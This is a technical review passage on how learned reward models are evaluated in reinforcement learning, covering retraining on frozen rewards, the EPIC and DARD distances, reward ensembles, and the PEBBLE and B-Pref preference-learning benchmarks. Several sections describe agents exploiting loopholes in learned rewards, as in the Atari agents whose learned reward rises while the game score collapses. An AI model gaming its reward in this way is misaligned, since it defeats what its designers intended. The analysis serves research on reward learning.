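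The amount of policy training is a better candidate, because Gleave and colleagues' results changed along with it. In the training maze, the ground truth return was −5.99 in the first version of their paper and −5.19 in the final version, while the regression return went from −6.99 to −5.47. Regression therefore rose by 1.52, compared with 0.80 for the ground truth. The listed regression settings are the same in both versions, but PPO's batches shrank from 16,384 transitions to 4,096, which raised the number of gradient updates over one million steps from about 980 to about 3,900. However, other PPO settings changed too, and the differences in return are not large compared to the noise.

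If Wulfe and colleagues used their listed PPO settings in the maze but kept the original one million steps, they would also have made about 980 updates. If they trained for eight or ten million steps, as on their other tasks, they would have made 7,800 to 9,800 updates, and too little training would no longer be a plausible explanation. The number of steps is therefore the most important value missing from the table.

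They also don't say which version of the paper they compared their returns with. Their −8.02 is only about one standard error from the first version's −6.99. But their ground-truth result is 1.26 points better than that version's, so one of the two rows would still not match.

Discounting the reported returns could make some losses look smaller. Gleave and colleagues define the return as a discounted sum, and if they reported it that way, a penalty after 69 steps counts half as much as one at the start. A policy that reaches the goal area but never settles exactly on the goal loses most of its points late in the episode, so discounting would make it look better in the original figures than in the repeat. This could explain some of the gap between the groups, but not the gap within the repeat.

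The reward model does not seem to have been worse than the original. On transitions from a random policy, Wulfe and colleagues' regression reward has an EPIC distance of 0.015 from the ground truth, compared to 0.036 in the original. On expert transitions, both distances are 0.034. The calculations may use different discounts, but these distances don't explain a return three points below the ground truth's. The low return came either from a problem in policy training or from errors in the reward model that affect the policy but barely change the EPIC distance.

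### Why DARD gives such large distances

By DARD, the same reward model looks bad. Wulfe and colleagues computed DARD, EPIC and the plain Pearson distance, which makes no correction for shaping. They did this in the original maze and in a copy where every step lasts five times as long:

| Distance from ground truth | Original, random policy | Original, expert | Longer step, random policy | Longer step, expert |
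|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARD | 0.195 | 0.480 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| Plain Pearson | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.020 |

A DARD distance of 0.480 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.54. On Reacher, the preference reward that led to very poor policies had a DARD distance of 0.251 on expert transitions.

The reason lies in what DARD subtracts. Suppose the reward r depends only on the state the agent is leaving. DARD's four terms then become

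r(s) + γr(s′) − r(s) − γE[r(S′)] = γ(r(s′) − E[r(S′)]),

where S′ is a state the agent could have reached from s. The reward of the current state cancels, and what remains is how much better the new state is than the average alternative. In Point Maze the ground-truth reward also depends on the action, and that part survives too. But one step moves the point only a tiny distance, so all the alternatives are almost equally good and the remainder is very small. The network's errors need not shrink with it.

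Suppose the reward typically varies by 0.3 across the maze, the network's errors are typically 0.005, and the quantity left after the subtraction is typically 0.01. The errors are small relative to the reward's variation, so the plain Pearson distance is about 0.008. If the errors stay the same size after the subtraction, they are half as large as the remaining quantity, and the DARD distance is about 0.23. If a longer step raises that quantity to 0.05, the DARD distance falls to about 0.05.

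In the experiment, the longer step reduced the DARD distance by a factor of 12 for the random policy and 10 for the expert. This is more than the example predicts, partly because the network also fitted the modified task better. The EPIC distances also fell, by factors of 2.3 and 1.3. Dividing by these factors leaves reductions of about 5 and 7.5 times for the longer step itself, which supports Wulfe and colleagues' explanation.

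They point out two features of the task that make it easy for EPIC. First, the ground-truth reward doesn't depend on the next state, so a network trained on it learns to ignore the next state, and EPIC's impossible jumps barely change the network's output. Second, they followed the original experiment and trained the network on the unshaped reward, so there was hardly any shaping to remove. The plain Pearson distance is already close to 0, and EPIC's correction makes the distances slightly larger. Point Maze with a regression reward is therefore a poor test of any method designed to deal with shaping.

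Wulfe and colleagues conclude that DARD performs poorly in the maze. However, they tested only one learned reward there, so the test could not show DARD ranking learned rewards incorrectly. They based their conclusion on DARD's disagreement with EPIC about a reward that seemed good, but policies trained on that reward did badly. The disagreement and the poor policies could both come from errors that are negligible across the whole maze but large compared with the differences between neighbouring places. For example, if the learned reward peaks slightly to one side of the goal, the agent will stop there. If the penalty is the distance to the goal, stopping 0.033 units away for 100 steps lowers the return by 3.3 points, roughly the observed gap.

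The results with the longer step fit this idea. The mean return was −2.10 ± 0.06 for the ground truth and −2.59 ± 0.10 for regression, so the regression policies lost 23% more than the ground-truth policies, compared with 70% more in the original maze. The return improved along with the DARD distance, but the better fit of the reward model could also explain this. Testing the idea would require several regression models with similar EPIC distances, to see whether those with larger DARD distances lead to lower returns.

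### Variation that a mean return hides

Other researchers had already studied how much reinforcement learning results vary between seeds. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) credit Henderson and colleagues (2018) and Agarwal and colleagues (2021) with showing that a fair comparison based on a few runs needs statistically meaningful measures. They study a different kind of variation themselves, the spread of returns when a single trained policy runs many times.

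They trained policies for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, with ten seeds per setting, and ran each policy 256 times. They measured the spread of the returns with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the returns from their median. With SAC, the typical MAD on HalfCheetah was about 151 when only the starting position was random. On Ant it was 1.7 with random starting positions and 119 when noise also disturbed the actions. The number of episodes needed for a reliable mean therefore depends on the task and the source of the noise.

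This variation probably adds little to the standard errors in the Point Maze repeat, because Wulfe and colleagues ran every policy for a million steps, enough to average out most differences between episodes. But the mean doesn't show how a policy fell short. A policy that scores −8 every time and one that scores −5 in 88% of episodes and −30 in the other 12% both average −8. The first is always slightly imprecise, which would fit a reward that peaks beside the goal. The second sometimes fails completely, perhaps because it gets stuck at the wall, which would point to a problem in policy training or a false peak in the reward elsewhere in the maze.

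MAD would miss the difference between these two policies. Most of the second policy's returns equal its median of −5, so its MAD is 0, the same as for the policy that always scores −8. Flageat and colleagues' own example has the same problem. Their robot cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs 15% of the time. If the good breakfasts are all about equally good, the robot's MAD is close to 0. They propose ranking policies by mean return minus a multiple of MAD, which would hardly penalise this robot for the burnt eggs. The standard deviation, which they report as an alternative, does capture this kind of variation, and is about 8 for the second maze policy.

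### Rerunning the experiment

The code for the original experiment is public, in a software library from HumanCompatibleAI, a research group at UC Berkeley. According to the library's page, *Evaluating Rewards* (2019), a single script trains the expert, learns rewards with every method in the comparison, trains policies on those rewards and evaluates the policies. The script should also show details the paper omits, such as the size of the policy network and the data used for regression. The group last changed the code in October 2023, and the project had six open issues in June 2025. Wulfe and colleagues also released their code, as supplementary material.

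Computing time is not much of an obstacle. If a Point Maze policy takes about 16 minutes to train, as policies did on Gleave and colleagues' toy task, then training 46 seeds on each of two rewards would take about 25 hours on one workstation. Training 46 regression models would take additional time.

A useful rerun would swap the reward models between the two experiments, training policies with Wulfe and colleagues' PPO on a regression model from the original script, and with the original PPO on one of Wulfe and colleagues' models. If the low returns occur with the same reward model under both PPO implementations, reward learning is the cause. If they occur with the same PPO implementation on both reward models, policy training is the cause.

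Another check is to score the policies trained on the ground-truth reward with the regression reward, which needs no new training if the policies and reward models from the repeat still exist. If these policies earn more regression reward than the policies trained on it, PPO failed to optimise the learned reward, and the return of −8.02 is little evidence of how good that reward was.

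## HalfCheetah: training a new policy on a frozen learned reward

In Point Maze, AIRL's training-time policies did well, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed. McKinney and colleagues looked for the same gap in preference learning, where researchers usually report only the training-time policy's return. They tested for it by retraining, which means freezing the reward model, training a new, randomly initialised policy on it, and measuring that policy's ground-truth return.

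### The experiment

HalfCheetah's ground-truth reward is a weighted sum of forward speed and a penalty for large actions. McKinney and colleagues used the version from the seals library, which adds the robot's horizontal position to the observation.

Each run of reward learning had 50 rounds. In each round, the policy trained on the current reward model with SAC, a script labelled about 40 pairs of 50-step segments, and the reward model trained on the labels. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, but the training budget, meaning the total number of simulator steps available to the training-time policy, ranged from 1 million to 8 million. The policy trained for 20,000 steps per round with the smallest budget and 160,000 with the largest.

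For each budget, McKinney and colleagues ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each learned reward, with the same SAC settings as before. A larger budget raised the return of the policy trained during reward learning but lowered the return of the retrained policies. Someone who chose the budget by the first of these returns, the usual measure, would pick the rewards that were worst for training new policies. Zhang and colleagues later found something similar with AIRL, where using SAC instead of PPO produced better imitators but less transferable rewards.

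The paper shows these returns as curves with 90% confidence bands. The 50 retrained policies per budget share ten reward models, so they are not independent, and the bands are too narrow if the calculation assumed they were. But ten reward models per budget are still much better evidence than the single AIRL reward behind each of Gleave and colleagues' results.

The two kinds of policy also received differently scaled rewards. During reward learning, McKinney and colleagues rescaled the reward model's output to mean zero and unit standard deviation. For retraining, they used the raw output with a different normalisation. This could lower the retrained policies' returns in general, but it doesn't obviously explain why the returns fall as the budget grows.

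### Which segments the script compares

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons are the cause. In an example data set from a run with 8 million steps, nearly all the segments had high ground-truth returns, while one from a run with 1 million steps covered the range from low to high more evenly. A reward model trained almost entirely on good running may fit those segments closely but give poor guidance to a policy that hasn't yet learned to run.

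The budget could have this effect by changing how many comparisons show bad or mediocre running. Suppose the policy needs 500,000 steps to learn to run reasonably well, and each round compares segments from the current policy. With the small budget, this learning takes 25 rounds, so about 1,000 of the 2,000 comparisons show bad or mediocre running. With the large budget, it takes about three rounds, so only 125 do.

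However, McKinney and colleagues did not test this hypothesis directly. Changing the budget affects both the comparisons and how thoroughly the policy exploits each intermediate reward model. A direct test would keep the budget at 8 million steps and replace some of the comparisons with pairs from early in training. If the hypothesis is right, the retrained policies should improve.

It is also unclear what is wrong with the learned rewards. They may score good running highest but be nearly flat or misleading among bad gaits, so that a new policy never learns to run well. Or they may score some useless movement higher than running. Scoring both policies with the learned reward would distinguish these possibilities, but McKinney and colleagues report only ground-truth returns for HalfCheetah.

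### False peaks in a grid world

False peaks are easier to study in a small grid, where one can look at the reward of every cell. In the "stay inside" task of McKinney and colleagues, a wall with a two-cell gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an outside half and an inside half. The agent earns the ground-truth reward, which ranges from −1 to 10, by staying inside. The script labelled 2,500 pairs of 30-step segments, a tenth of which came from random movement at the start.

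The policy used during training spends most of its time inside, so few comparisons show the outside cells. The reward network receives the agent's position as a list with a 1 for the current cell and a 0 for every other cell. Each cell therefore has its own input weights, which training changes only if the cell appears in a comparison. For a cell that never appears, the network combines random initial weights with later layers fitted to other cells, and can output a very high reward.

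The training-time policy may never reach such a cell. But for retraining, McKinney and colleagues directly computed the best policy for the frozen reward plus a small bonus for varied actions, so the retrained policy was certain to exploit any false peak that was worth the steps needed to reach it. A low return therefore can't result from a failure of policy training, as it can on HalfCheetah. Across 20 seeds with a single reward network, some retrained policies did much better than their training-time policies, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero.

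### Ensembles of reward networks

McKinney and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an ensemble of five reward networks. Each network was trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their individually normalised outputs. With the ensemble, every retrained policy did at least as well as the corresponding training-time policy. The returns of the training-time policies barely changed, so the usual evaluation would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

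Averaging works because the networks make different errors in cells outside their training data. Suppose a network's outputs for 200 such cells vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest output will be about 2.7 on average. The average of five networks has a standard deviation of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, so its highest value will be about 1.2. If the best cell in the training data has a learned reward of 2, a policy optimised on a single network will usually go to a cell outside the data whose reward is falsely high, while one optimised on the ensemble will usually stay within the data.

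Averaging the networks in an ensemble doesn't remove errors they all share. On Reacher, five networks trained on the data of Tien and colleagues would probably all have learned to reward spinning. McKinney and colleagues used a single network on HalfCheetah, so their results don't show whether an ensemble would help there. If the comparisons contain too few examples of bad running, every network in the ensemble would lack the same information.

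Christiano and colleagues had used ensembles for another purpose, to choose which clips to show people. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because choosing clips this way worked no better than choosing them randomly and slowed training. That was reasonable given the returns of the policies trained alongside the reward models, but it may have made the reward models less suitable for training new policies.

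### A grid where more training did no harm

McKinney and colleagues also varied the training budget in a simpler 10-by-10 grid, where the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching another. The retrained and training-time policies both improved with more training at first and then levelled off, with the retrained policies doing slightly better. The evidence that a large budget is harmful therefore comes only from HalfCheetah.

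Yet the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the ground truth began to rise after 400,000 steps. The rewards were getting worse by this measure, but new policies trained on them did just as well. As Gleave and colleagues pointed out, a large distance doesn't necessarily reduce the return. In a grid with one goal, the reward model can be wrong about most cells as long as going to the goal still earns the most reward.

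McKinney and colleagues suggest that gradual failure is unlikely in small grids, because the training-time policy either finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round, so that retraining leads to the same behaviour, or explores too little for reward learning to work at all.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues had already found retraining failures in a brief 2018 experiment. They first trained agents and reward models together on nine Atari games, with up to 6,800 synthetic labels per run. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

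The new agent did not do significantly better than the agents from joint training in any game, although it had a finished reward model from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The comparison even favoured the frozen rewards, since they came from the best run in each game, while the joint training results were averages over all runs.

The cause is clear here because Ibarz and colleagues plotted the game score and the learned reward together. As the agents trained, the learned reward rose sharply while the score plummeted. The agents were optimising the reward successfully by exploiting loopholes in it.

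Ibarz and colleagues had found that the learned reward for Montezuma's Revenge, summed over 25 or 1,000 steps of ordinary play by the trained agent, followed the game score well. They think some reward models are exploitable because the timing of their rewards is slightly wrong. For example, if the learned reward comes just before the agent picks up a key, the agent can approach the key over and over without taking it.

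The new agent probably explored differently and found loopholes that the old agent had never tried. In joint training, the next batch of labels would have penalised this behaviour. The reward models probably hadn't forgotten earlier mistakes, as AIRL's rewards had, because they kept training on all the comparisons collected so far. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when the feedback had stopped, and concluded that a person should keep giving feedback while the agent trains. McKinney and colleagues saw the same kind of failure but concluded that researchers should test whether the reward works without further feedback.

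### A wrong reward that trains good policies

Retraining can also make a reward look better than it is. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward network by regression on an expert's transitions in a small grid world. A goal block appears in one of two corners, and the ground-truth reward is 1 if the agent moves onto the place where the goal was and 0 otherwise. The network seemed to ignore the earlier image and output 0 if the new image contained a goal block and 1 if it did not.

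Michaud and colleagues suspected this from saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output, and confirmed it with images they made by hand. When they deleted the goal block, the output was close to 1 although the agent had reached nothing. When a second goal was in view, reaching the first gave an output close to 0, and with many goals the output was clearly negative.

New policies trained with PPO on the learned reward earned nearly the same ground-truth returns as policies trained on the true reward, both in this grid and in another with a goal in both corners. This was true in the second grid even though the learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so its values were wrong almost everywhere. Covering a goal still hid one block from view and raised the learned reward, which was enough to lead the agent there.

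The reward thus passed both a retraining test and a test in a changed environment. Michaud and colleagues point out that it would fail if the grid contained an object that deletes all the goal blocks, because the agent would go to that object and earn nothing. Successful retraining therefore shows that the reward works in the situations the new policy encounters, but not that the network has learned what the task is.

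In two Atari games, retraining on rewards learned by regression went less well. Michaud and colleagues trained the reward networks with the score visible on the screen, then trained PPO policies for 10 million steps with and without the score display:

| Game | Score display | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
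| Seaquest | Visible | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

In Seaquest, the reward network relied mostly on the score display, because a change in the digits shows that the agent has just scored. Removing the display made the network's outputs much noisier, but the policy trained on them got 58% of the return of one trained on the true reward, compared with 41% when the display was visible. This improvement is probably due to chance. The true reward doesn't depend on the display, yet the return from training on it fell by almost half without the display, so returns in this game seem to vary a lot between runs. The display is still a shortcut that a reward-learning benchmark should block, as Ibarz and colleagues did by covering it with a black background.

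### Why accurate predictions are not enough

A reward model can be accurate on its training distribution and still produce a bad policy when a new one is trained on it. Suppose correct behaviour earns 1 per step, and some odd behaviour earns 0 and makes up 0.1% of the training transitions. The reward model outputs 5 for the odd behaviour and is exact everywhere else. Its average error is only 0.005, but a new policy trained to maximise it will always produce the odd behaviour and earn no true reward.

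To rule this out, the average error would have to be below 0.001, because the output for the odd behaviour must stay below 1. If that behaviour made up only a millionth of the data, the average error would have to be below a millionth. If it never appeared, no test on such data could detect the problem. Accuracy therefore helps predict the result of retraining only to the extent that the data cover what a new policy might do.

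The discrepancy was large in one of Tien and colleagues' assistive-robot tasks, in which a robot has to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The reward model predicted 92.8% of unseen comparisons correctly, but policies trained on it succeeded in only 1.3% of episodes, compared with 97.0% for policies trained on the ground-truth reward. The failed policies scored higher than the successful ones under the learned reward (16.6 against 10.3), so the fault lay in the reward. More data, a larger network and noise-free labels did not solve the problem, even after the researchers removed irrelevant inputs. Performance improved sharply once they gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether the robot had just completed a scratch.

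Small differences in a reward model's accuracy are also a poor guide to how good the resulting policy will be. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had trained on less data. They also sampled some labels using Bradley-Terry probabilities, as McKinney and colleagues did. Reward models trained on these labels had a test accuracy at least as high as those trained on noise-free labels, but led to far worse policies.

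### Retraining in newer work

Some later papers also evaluate learned rewards by retraining. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) reports both the results of adversarial training and the returns of new SAC policies trained on the recovered rewards. In one setting, none of the new policies trained on these rewards made the four-legged Ant move at all.

*MAVRL* (2026) retrains policies under changed dynamics, such as stronger wind in a moon-landing task or less reliable actions in a grid. Rewards learned from several types of feedback generally held up better than those learned from one. The paper describes this procedure as isolating reward quality from policy optimisation, which is too strong because a new policy can still fail to optimise a good reward.

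The closest follow-up to the HalfCheetah experiment is by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method learns a correction from preferences and adds it to a flawed handwritten reward. They then trained new policies with different seeds on the repaired rewards, and these were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. One plausible reason is that the handwritten part still gives sensible values in situations that the preferences don't cover.

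Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained the new policies for longer than during reward learning. This improved the results in the pandemic task, but in glucose monitoring the policy deteriorated after substantially more training. They recommend retraining for the same number of steps as during reward learning. This is sensible advice, but it means that the reward is safe to use only with limited optimisation, and a retraining test that stops early can miss this deterioration.

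### If only the policy matters

This arguably doesn't matter to someone who only wants a policy, because they can keep the training-time policy, which runs well, and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this for a policy that only has to work passably well in the exact training environment. But they argue that such a method should be called preference-based policy learning rather than reward learning, since the reward model is just an aid to training.

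This dispute is partly about terminology, but it also affects how to interpret a reported return. The training-time policy's return is a fair measure of a method for producing policies. It is weak evidence about the reward model, which on HalfCheetah became less useful for training a new policy as that return rose.

McKinney and colleagues also point out that a reusable reward would be useful if someone later wanted to train a policy with a more powerful algorithm or a different network architecture. Their HalfCheetah experiment doesn't test this, because the new policies used the same algorithm and settings as the old ones. A more powerful algorithm might do better if SAC was failing to optimise the rewards, or worse if the learned rewards are high for some poor behaviour that SAC did not find.

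## Preference learning on locomotion and manipulation tasks

Most results in preference learning come from simulated robots that walk, run or handle objects, and nearly all are the returns of policies produced during training. These returns are hard to compare across papers, even as a measure of how well a method produces policies, because the papers differ in the number of preference labels, the script that provides them and the number of runs.

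### The robot experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues used eight tasks: Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah, Ant, Reacher, and balancing a single and a double pendulum. For each task, they compared one run trained on 700 human labels with runs trained on 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels. The clips being compared lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. A quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy. The labelling rate then fell, reaching half its initial value after two million steps.

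On most tasks, human labels were no better than synthetic ones. Human error may explain this, but so may the contractors' instructions, which described slightly different tasks from the ground-truth rewards. For Hopper and Walker, contractors had to judge clips by movement to the right and use height only to break ties. For Reacher, they had to prefer a clip in which the arm stays at an intermediate distance from the target to one in which it is near the target for a while and then far away. A script that adds up distances would rate the two clips equally if the average distance is the same.

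Christiano and colleagues also tested other kinds of labels, generated by a script, with five runs per setting. For the same number of labels, comparing single steps worked much less well than comparing clips. On the robots, a reward model trained on comparisons did much better than one trained to predict each clip's true total reward, although the totals contain more information. They think the totals were harder to fit because the scale of the rewards varies so much.

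### Reproducing the method

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes an attempt to implement the method from scratch. Rahtz planned for it to take three months as a side project, but it took about eight. Computing cost him about $850. He used 442 GPU-hours and 7,700 CPU-hours on rented machines, plus 1,500 hours on his university's cluster.

Debugging the method until it worked in one supposedly simple environment took Rahtz four times as long as the first implementation. His most time-consuming mistake, which delayed him by a couple of months, was forgetting to normalise the images used to train the reward model, although he had normalised those the policy received. The reward model still predicted comparisons well, so its accuracy did not reveal the mistake. Training improved a lot when he used the difference between successive frames as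 input, and this pointed to the mistake because taking the difference happens to remove the constant background.

Another error involved dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The reward model should process both clips of a pair identically, but Rahtz's code switched off different parts for each clip. Correcting this broke training completely but did not change the reward model's accuracy. As in the later Reacher experiments by Tien and colleagues, accuracy on comparisons poorly predicted whether a policy could learn from the reward.

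Near the end of the project, Rahtz reran a job that had trained a dot to move to the centre of a square. With identical settings, only one of three copies succeeded. If the true success rate is one in three, there is about a 30% chance that three runs of a correct implementation all fail, so a researcher who tries three seeds could easily look for a bug that doesn't exist. Rahtz describes work on this toy task and the video game Pong, not on the simulated robots, so his account is evidence about how hard the method is to implement and neither confirms nor contradicts the robot results.

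### PEBBLE

The 2017 method trained its policies with algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, which makes them slow. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, switched to SAC, which reuses stored experience. The difficulty is that each stored transition carries a reward from an older version of the reward model. PEBBLE deals with this in a loop:

1. **Exploration.** For the first 10,000 steps there are no labels. The agent earns log d, where d is the distance from its current state to the k-th nearest state in its stored experience. A distance of 2 earns 0.69 and a distance of 0.5 earns −0.69, so the agent seeks out unfamiliar states.
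2. **Labelling.** The algorithm picks pairs of segments about which the reward model is uncertain, and the teacher compares them.
3. **Reward update.** Three reward networks train on all the labels collected so far.
4. **Relabelling.** The algorithm recomputes the reward of every stored transition with the updated networks.
5. **Policy training.** SAC improves the policy on the stored experience until the next round of labelling, which returns to step 2.

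The exploration phase gives the teacher more useful clips to compare, since comparing two clips of a robot twitching on the ground reveals little about walking. Relabelling replaces old rewards with the reward model's current estimates. Without it, if the model once gave a stumble 0.8 and now gives it 0.1, SAC would keep learning from the 0.8.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel tested PEBBLE on three DeepMind Control tasks (Cheetah-run, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk), with ten runs per setting. With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the ground-truth reward. A version of the 2017 method that used PPO did not match PPO trained on the ground-truth reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. On Quadruped-walk, relabelling improved PEBBLE's returns significantly, and exploration improved them further. Exploration also helped the PPO version on Walker and Quadruped, so part of PEBBLE's lead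 came from a component that other methods could adopt.

### B-Pref's simulated teachers

These experiments used a script that never makes a mistake. The same three researchers and Anca Dragan therefore built *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with less reliable scripts. It has four tasks: Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk from DeepMind Control, and Button Press and Sweep Into from Meta-world, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent observes positions and velocities, not images, and every task has a dense reward, which gives the agent frequent guidance.

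For a segment of H steps with rewards r₁ to r_H, the script computes a weighted return

G = Σ γ^(H−t) · r_t

and prefers the first of two segments with probability

exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings. A larger β makes the teacher more reliable, and a γ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip. Each teacher changes one thing about the perfect one, the Oracle:

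| Teacher | Behaviour | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the higher return | β → ∞, γ = 1 |
| Stoc | Sometimes prefers the lower return, mostly in close cases | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten | Reverse the label with probability ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Declines to compare two bad segments | No label if both returns are below δ |
| Equal | Declares close cases a tie | Label (0.5, 0.5) if the returns differ by less than δ |
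| Myopic | Mostly judges the end of the clip | γ = 0.9 |

The threshold δ rises as the agent improves. It is 0.1 · (H/T) · R, where H is the segment length, T is the episode length, and R is the current policy's average return. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the average return is 600, a typical 50-step segment earns 30, and δ is 3. Skip therefore discards a pair if both segments earn less than a tenth of what is typical for the current policy.

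With a γ of 0.9, the Myopic teacher gives the last ten steps of a 50-step segment 65% of the weight and the first 25 steps about 7%. The Stoc teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the task's rewards, because β multiplies the raw return. If one task's rewards are ten times as large as another's, the teacher makes far fewer errors on the first task for the same relative difference between two segments.

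The paper also contains inconsistencies that could affect reimplementations of these teachers. Its appendix lists an error rate of 0 for Mistake, which would make that teacher identical to the Oracle, while the main text gives 0.1. The discussion of results describes Skip as leaving out pairs with similar behaviour, but the algorithm leaves out pairs in which both segments are bad.

### How B-Pref scores a method

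The score is the normalised return, the average return of the policy trained on preferences divided by that of a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. If these averages are 720 and 900, the score is 0.8. For the robot arm, Lee and colleagues use the share of successful episodes.

The definition doesn't specify which algorithm produces the denominator. If each method's return is divided by that of its own underlying algorithm, a PEBBLE policy with a return of 810 (compared with 900 for SAC) and a PPO-based policy with a return of 540 (compared with 600 for PPO) both score 0.9, although the PEBBLE policy walks much better.

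B-Pref reports the interquartile mean of ten runs, which is the average after dropping the best and worst quarters. This stops one lucky run from inflating the result, but it also hides occasional failures. If eight runs score 0.9 and two score 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.74 and the interquartile mean is 0.9. The share of failed runs would also be worth reporting for a method as erratic as the one Rahtz implemented.

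Manipulation tasks use far more labels than locomotion tasks. On Walker and Quadruped, PEBBLE's budgets are 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels, spread over ten rounds of labelling. On Walker these rounds are 20,000 steps apart, so the reward model stops changing after about 200,000 steps, and the partly trained policy then continues training on a fixed reward. On the robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE uses 10,000 or 20,000 labels. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano's contractors needed, 20,000 labels would take a person 17 to 28 hours.

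### Results under each teacher

PEBBLE beat PrefPPO, the PPO-based version of the 2017 method, in most of B-Pref's settings, with the largest gains on the robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, and often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, which give wrong answers. On Quadruped, Equal and Skip led to better results than the Oracle.

Lee and colleagues show these results in charts. A later paper, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), lists normalised scores for the same set of teachers, with Stoc apparently renamed "Noisy". The table shows its figures for 1,000 labels on Cheetah-run and 2,000 on Quadruped-walk, with the spread in brackets:

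| Teacher | PEBBLE, Cheetah-run | PrefPPO, Cheetah-run | PEBBLE, Quadruped-walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.87 (0.18) | 0.71 (0.06) | 0.94 (0.15) |
| Noisy | 0.82 (0.18) | 0.69 (0.09) | 0.56 (0.19) |
| Mistake | 0.82 (0.18) | 0.72 (0.09) | 0.55 (0.19) |
| Skip | 0.89 (0.17) | 0.71 (0.08) | 1.0 (0.16) |
| Equal | 0.91 (0.20) | 0.76 (0.07) | 1.1 (0.26) |
| Myopic | 0.87 (0.16) | 0.75 (0.07) | 0.93 (0.13) |

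Wrong answers from the teacher lower PEBBLE's score by about 40% on Quadruped-walk. On Cheetah-run, the difference between teachers is much smaller than the spread in scores. A method could therefore look robust to human error only because its creators tested it on Cheetah-run.

Equal's advantage over the Oracle plausibly comes from how the two label segments with nearly equal returns. If two segments earn 30.1 and 30.0, the Oracle still reports a clear preference, which trains the reward model to exaggerate a meaningless difference. Equal labels the pair as a tie, which trains the model to rate the two segments about equally.

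B-Pref also compared ways of choosing which pairs of segments to label. On Quadruped, choosing pairs for which the reward networks' predictions differ, or for which a single network's prediction is uncertain, worked better than choosing at random. With the Equal teacher, these methods received more ties than the others but still led to higher returns. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible didn't help. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the reward model to predict every answer with less confidence, on Walker with the Mistake teacher and found only marginal gains.

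To check the reward models, Lee and colleagues plotted the learned and ground-truth rewards over episodes of the trained policy and found them reasonably well aligned. But that policy had trained alongside the reward model. In the HalfCheetah and Point Maze experiments, learned rewards failed when a new policy trained on them from scratch. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that B-Pref doesn't explore whether learned rewards still work in environments with different dynamics or starting states.

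### PEBBLE as a baseline in later papers

Because the code for B-Pref is public, PEBBLE has become a standard baseline. In principle this should make it easy to see how much the result for one method varies between research groups. In practice, papers that use the same task seldom use the same number of labels. These are settings for PEBBLE on Walker-walk:

| Source | Labels | Runs |
|---|---|---|
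| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | 400 to 1,400 | 10 |
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 | 10 |
| *Query-Policy Misalignment* | 60, 100 or 150 | 5 |
| *Sample Complexity Bounds* | 100 | Several |

The last two papers are *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Both report results with 100 labels, a fifth of B-Pref's smallest budget. Lee and colleagues chose their settings for larger budgets, so PEBBLE may do worse with 100 labels than it would with settings chosen for that budget. *Sample Complexity Bounds* refers to "human preference labels", but the labels are probably synthetic because it runs PEBBLE from the B-Pref code, which uses scripted teachers.

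*Query-Policy Misalignment* reports that its method, QPA, consistently beats PEBBLE and *SURF* (2022). SURF extends the training data by using the reward model to label more pairs, but only when the model's confidence is above a threshold. The summary of results gives standard deviations over the last 10 or 100 evaluations of five seeds. Evaluations late in the same run are not independent, so each method effectively has only five data points for comparison.

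The paper's title suggests that QPA is designed to match the comparisons to the current policy. If so, its higher returns may come with learned rewards that are less useful for retraining. McKinney and colleagues suspected that comparisons dominated by a good current policy caused this problem on HalfCheetah. A test that reports only the training-time policy's return would not detect it.

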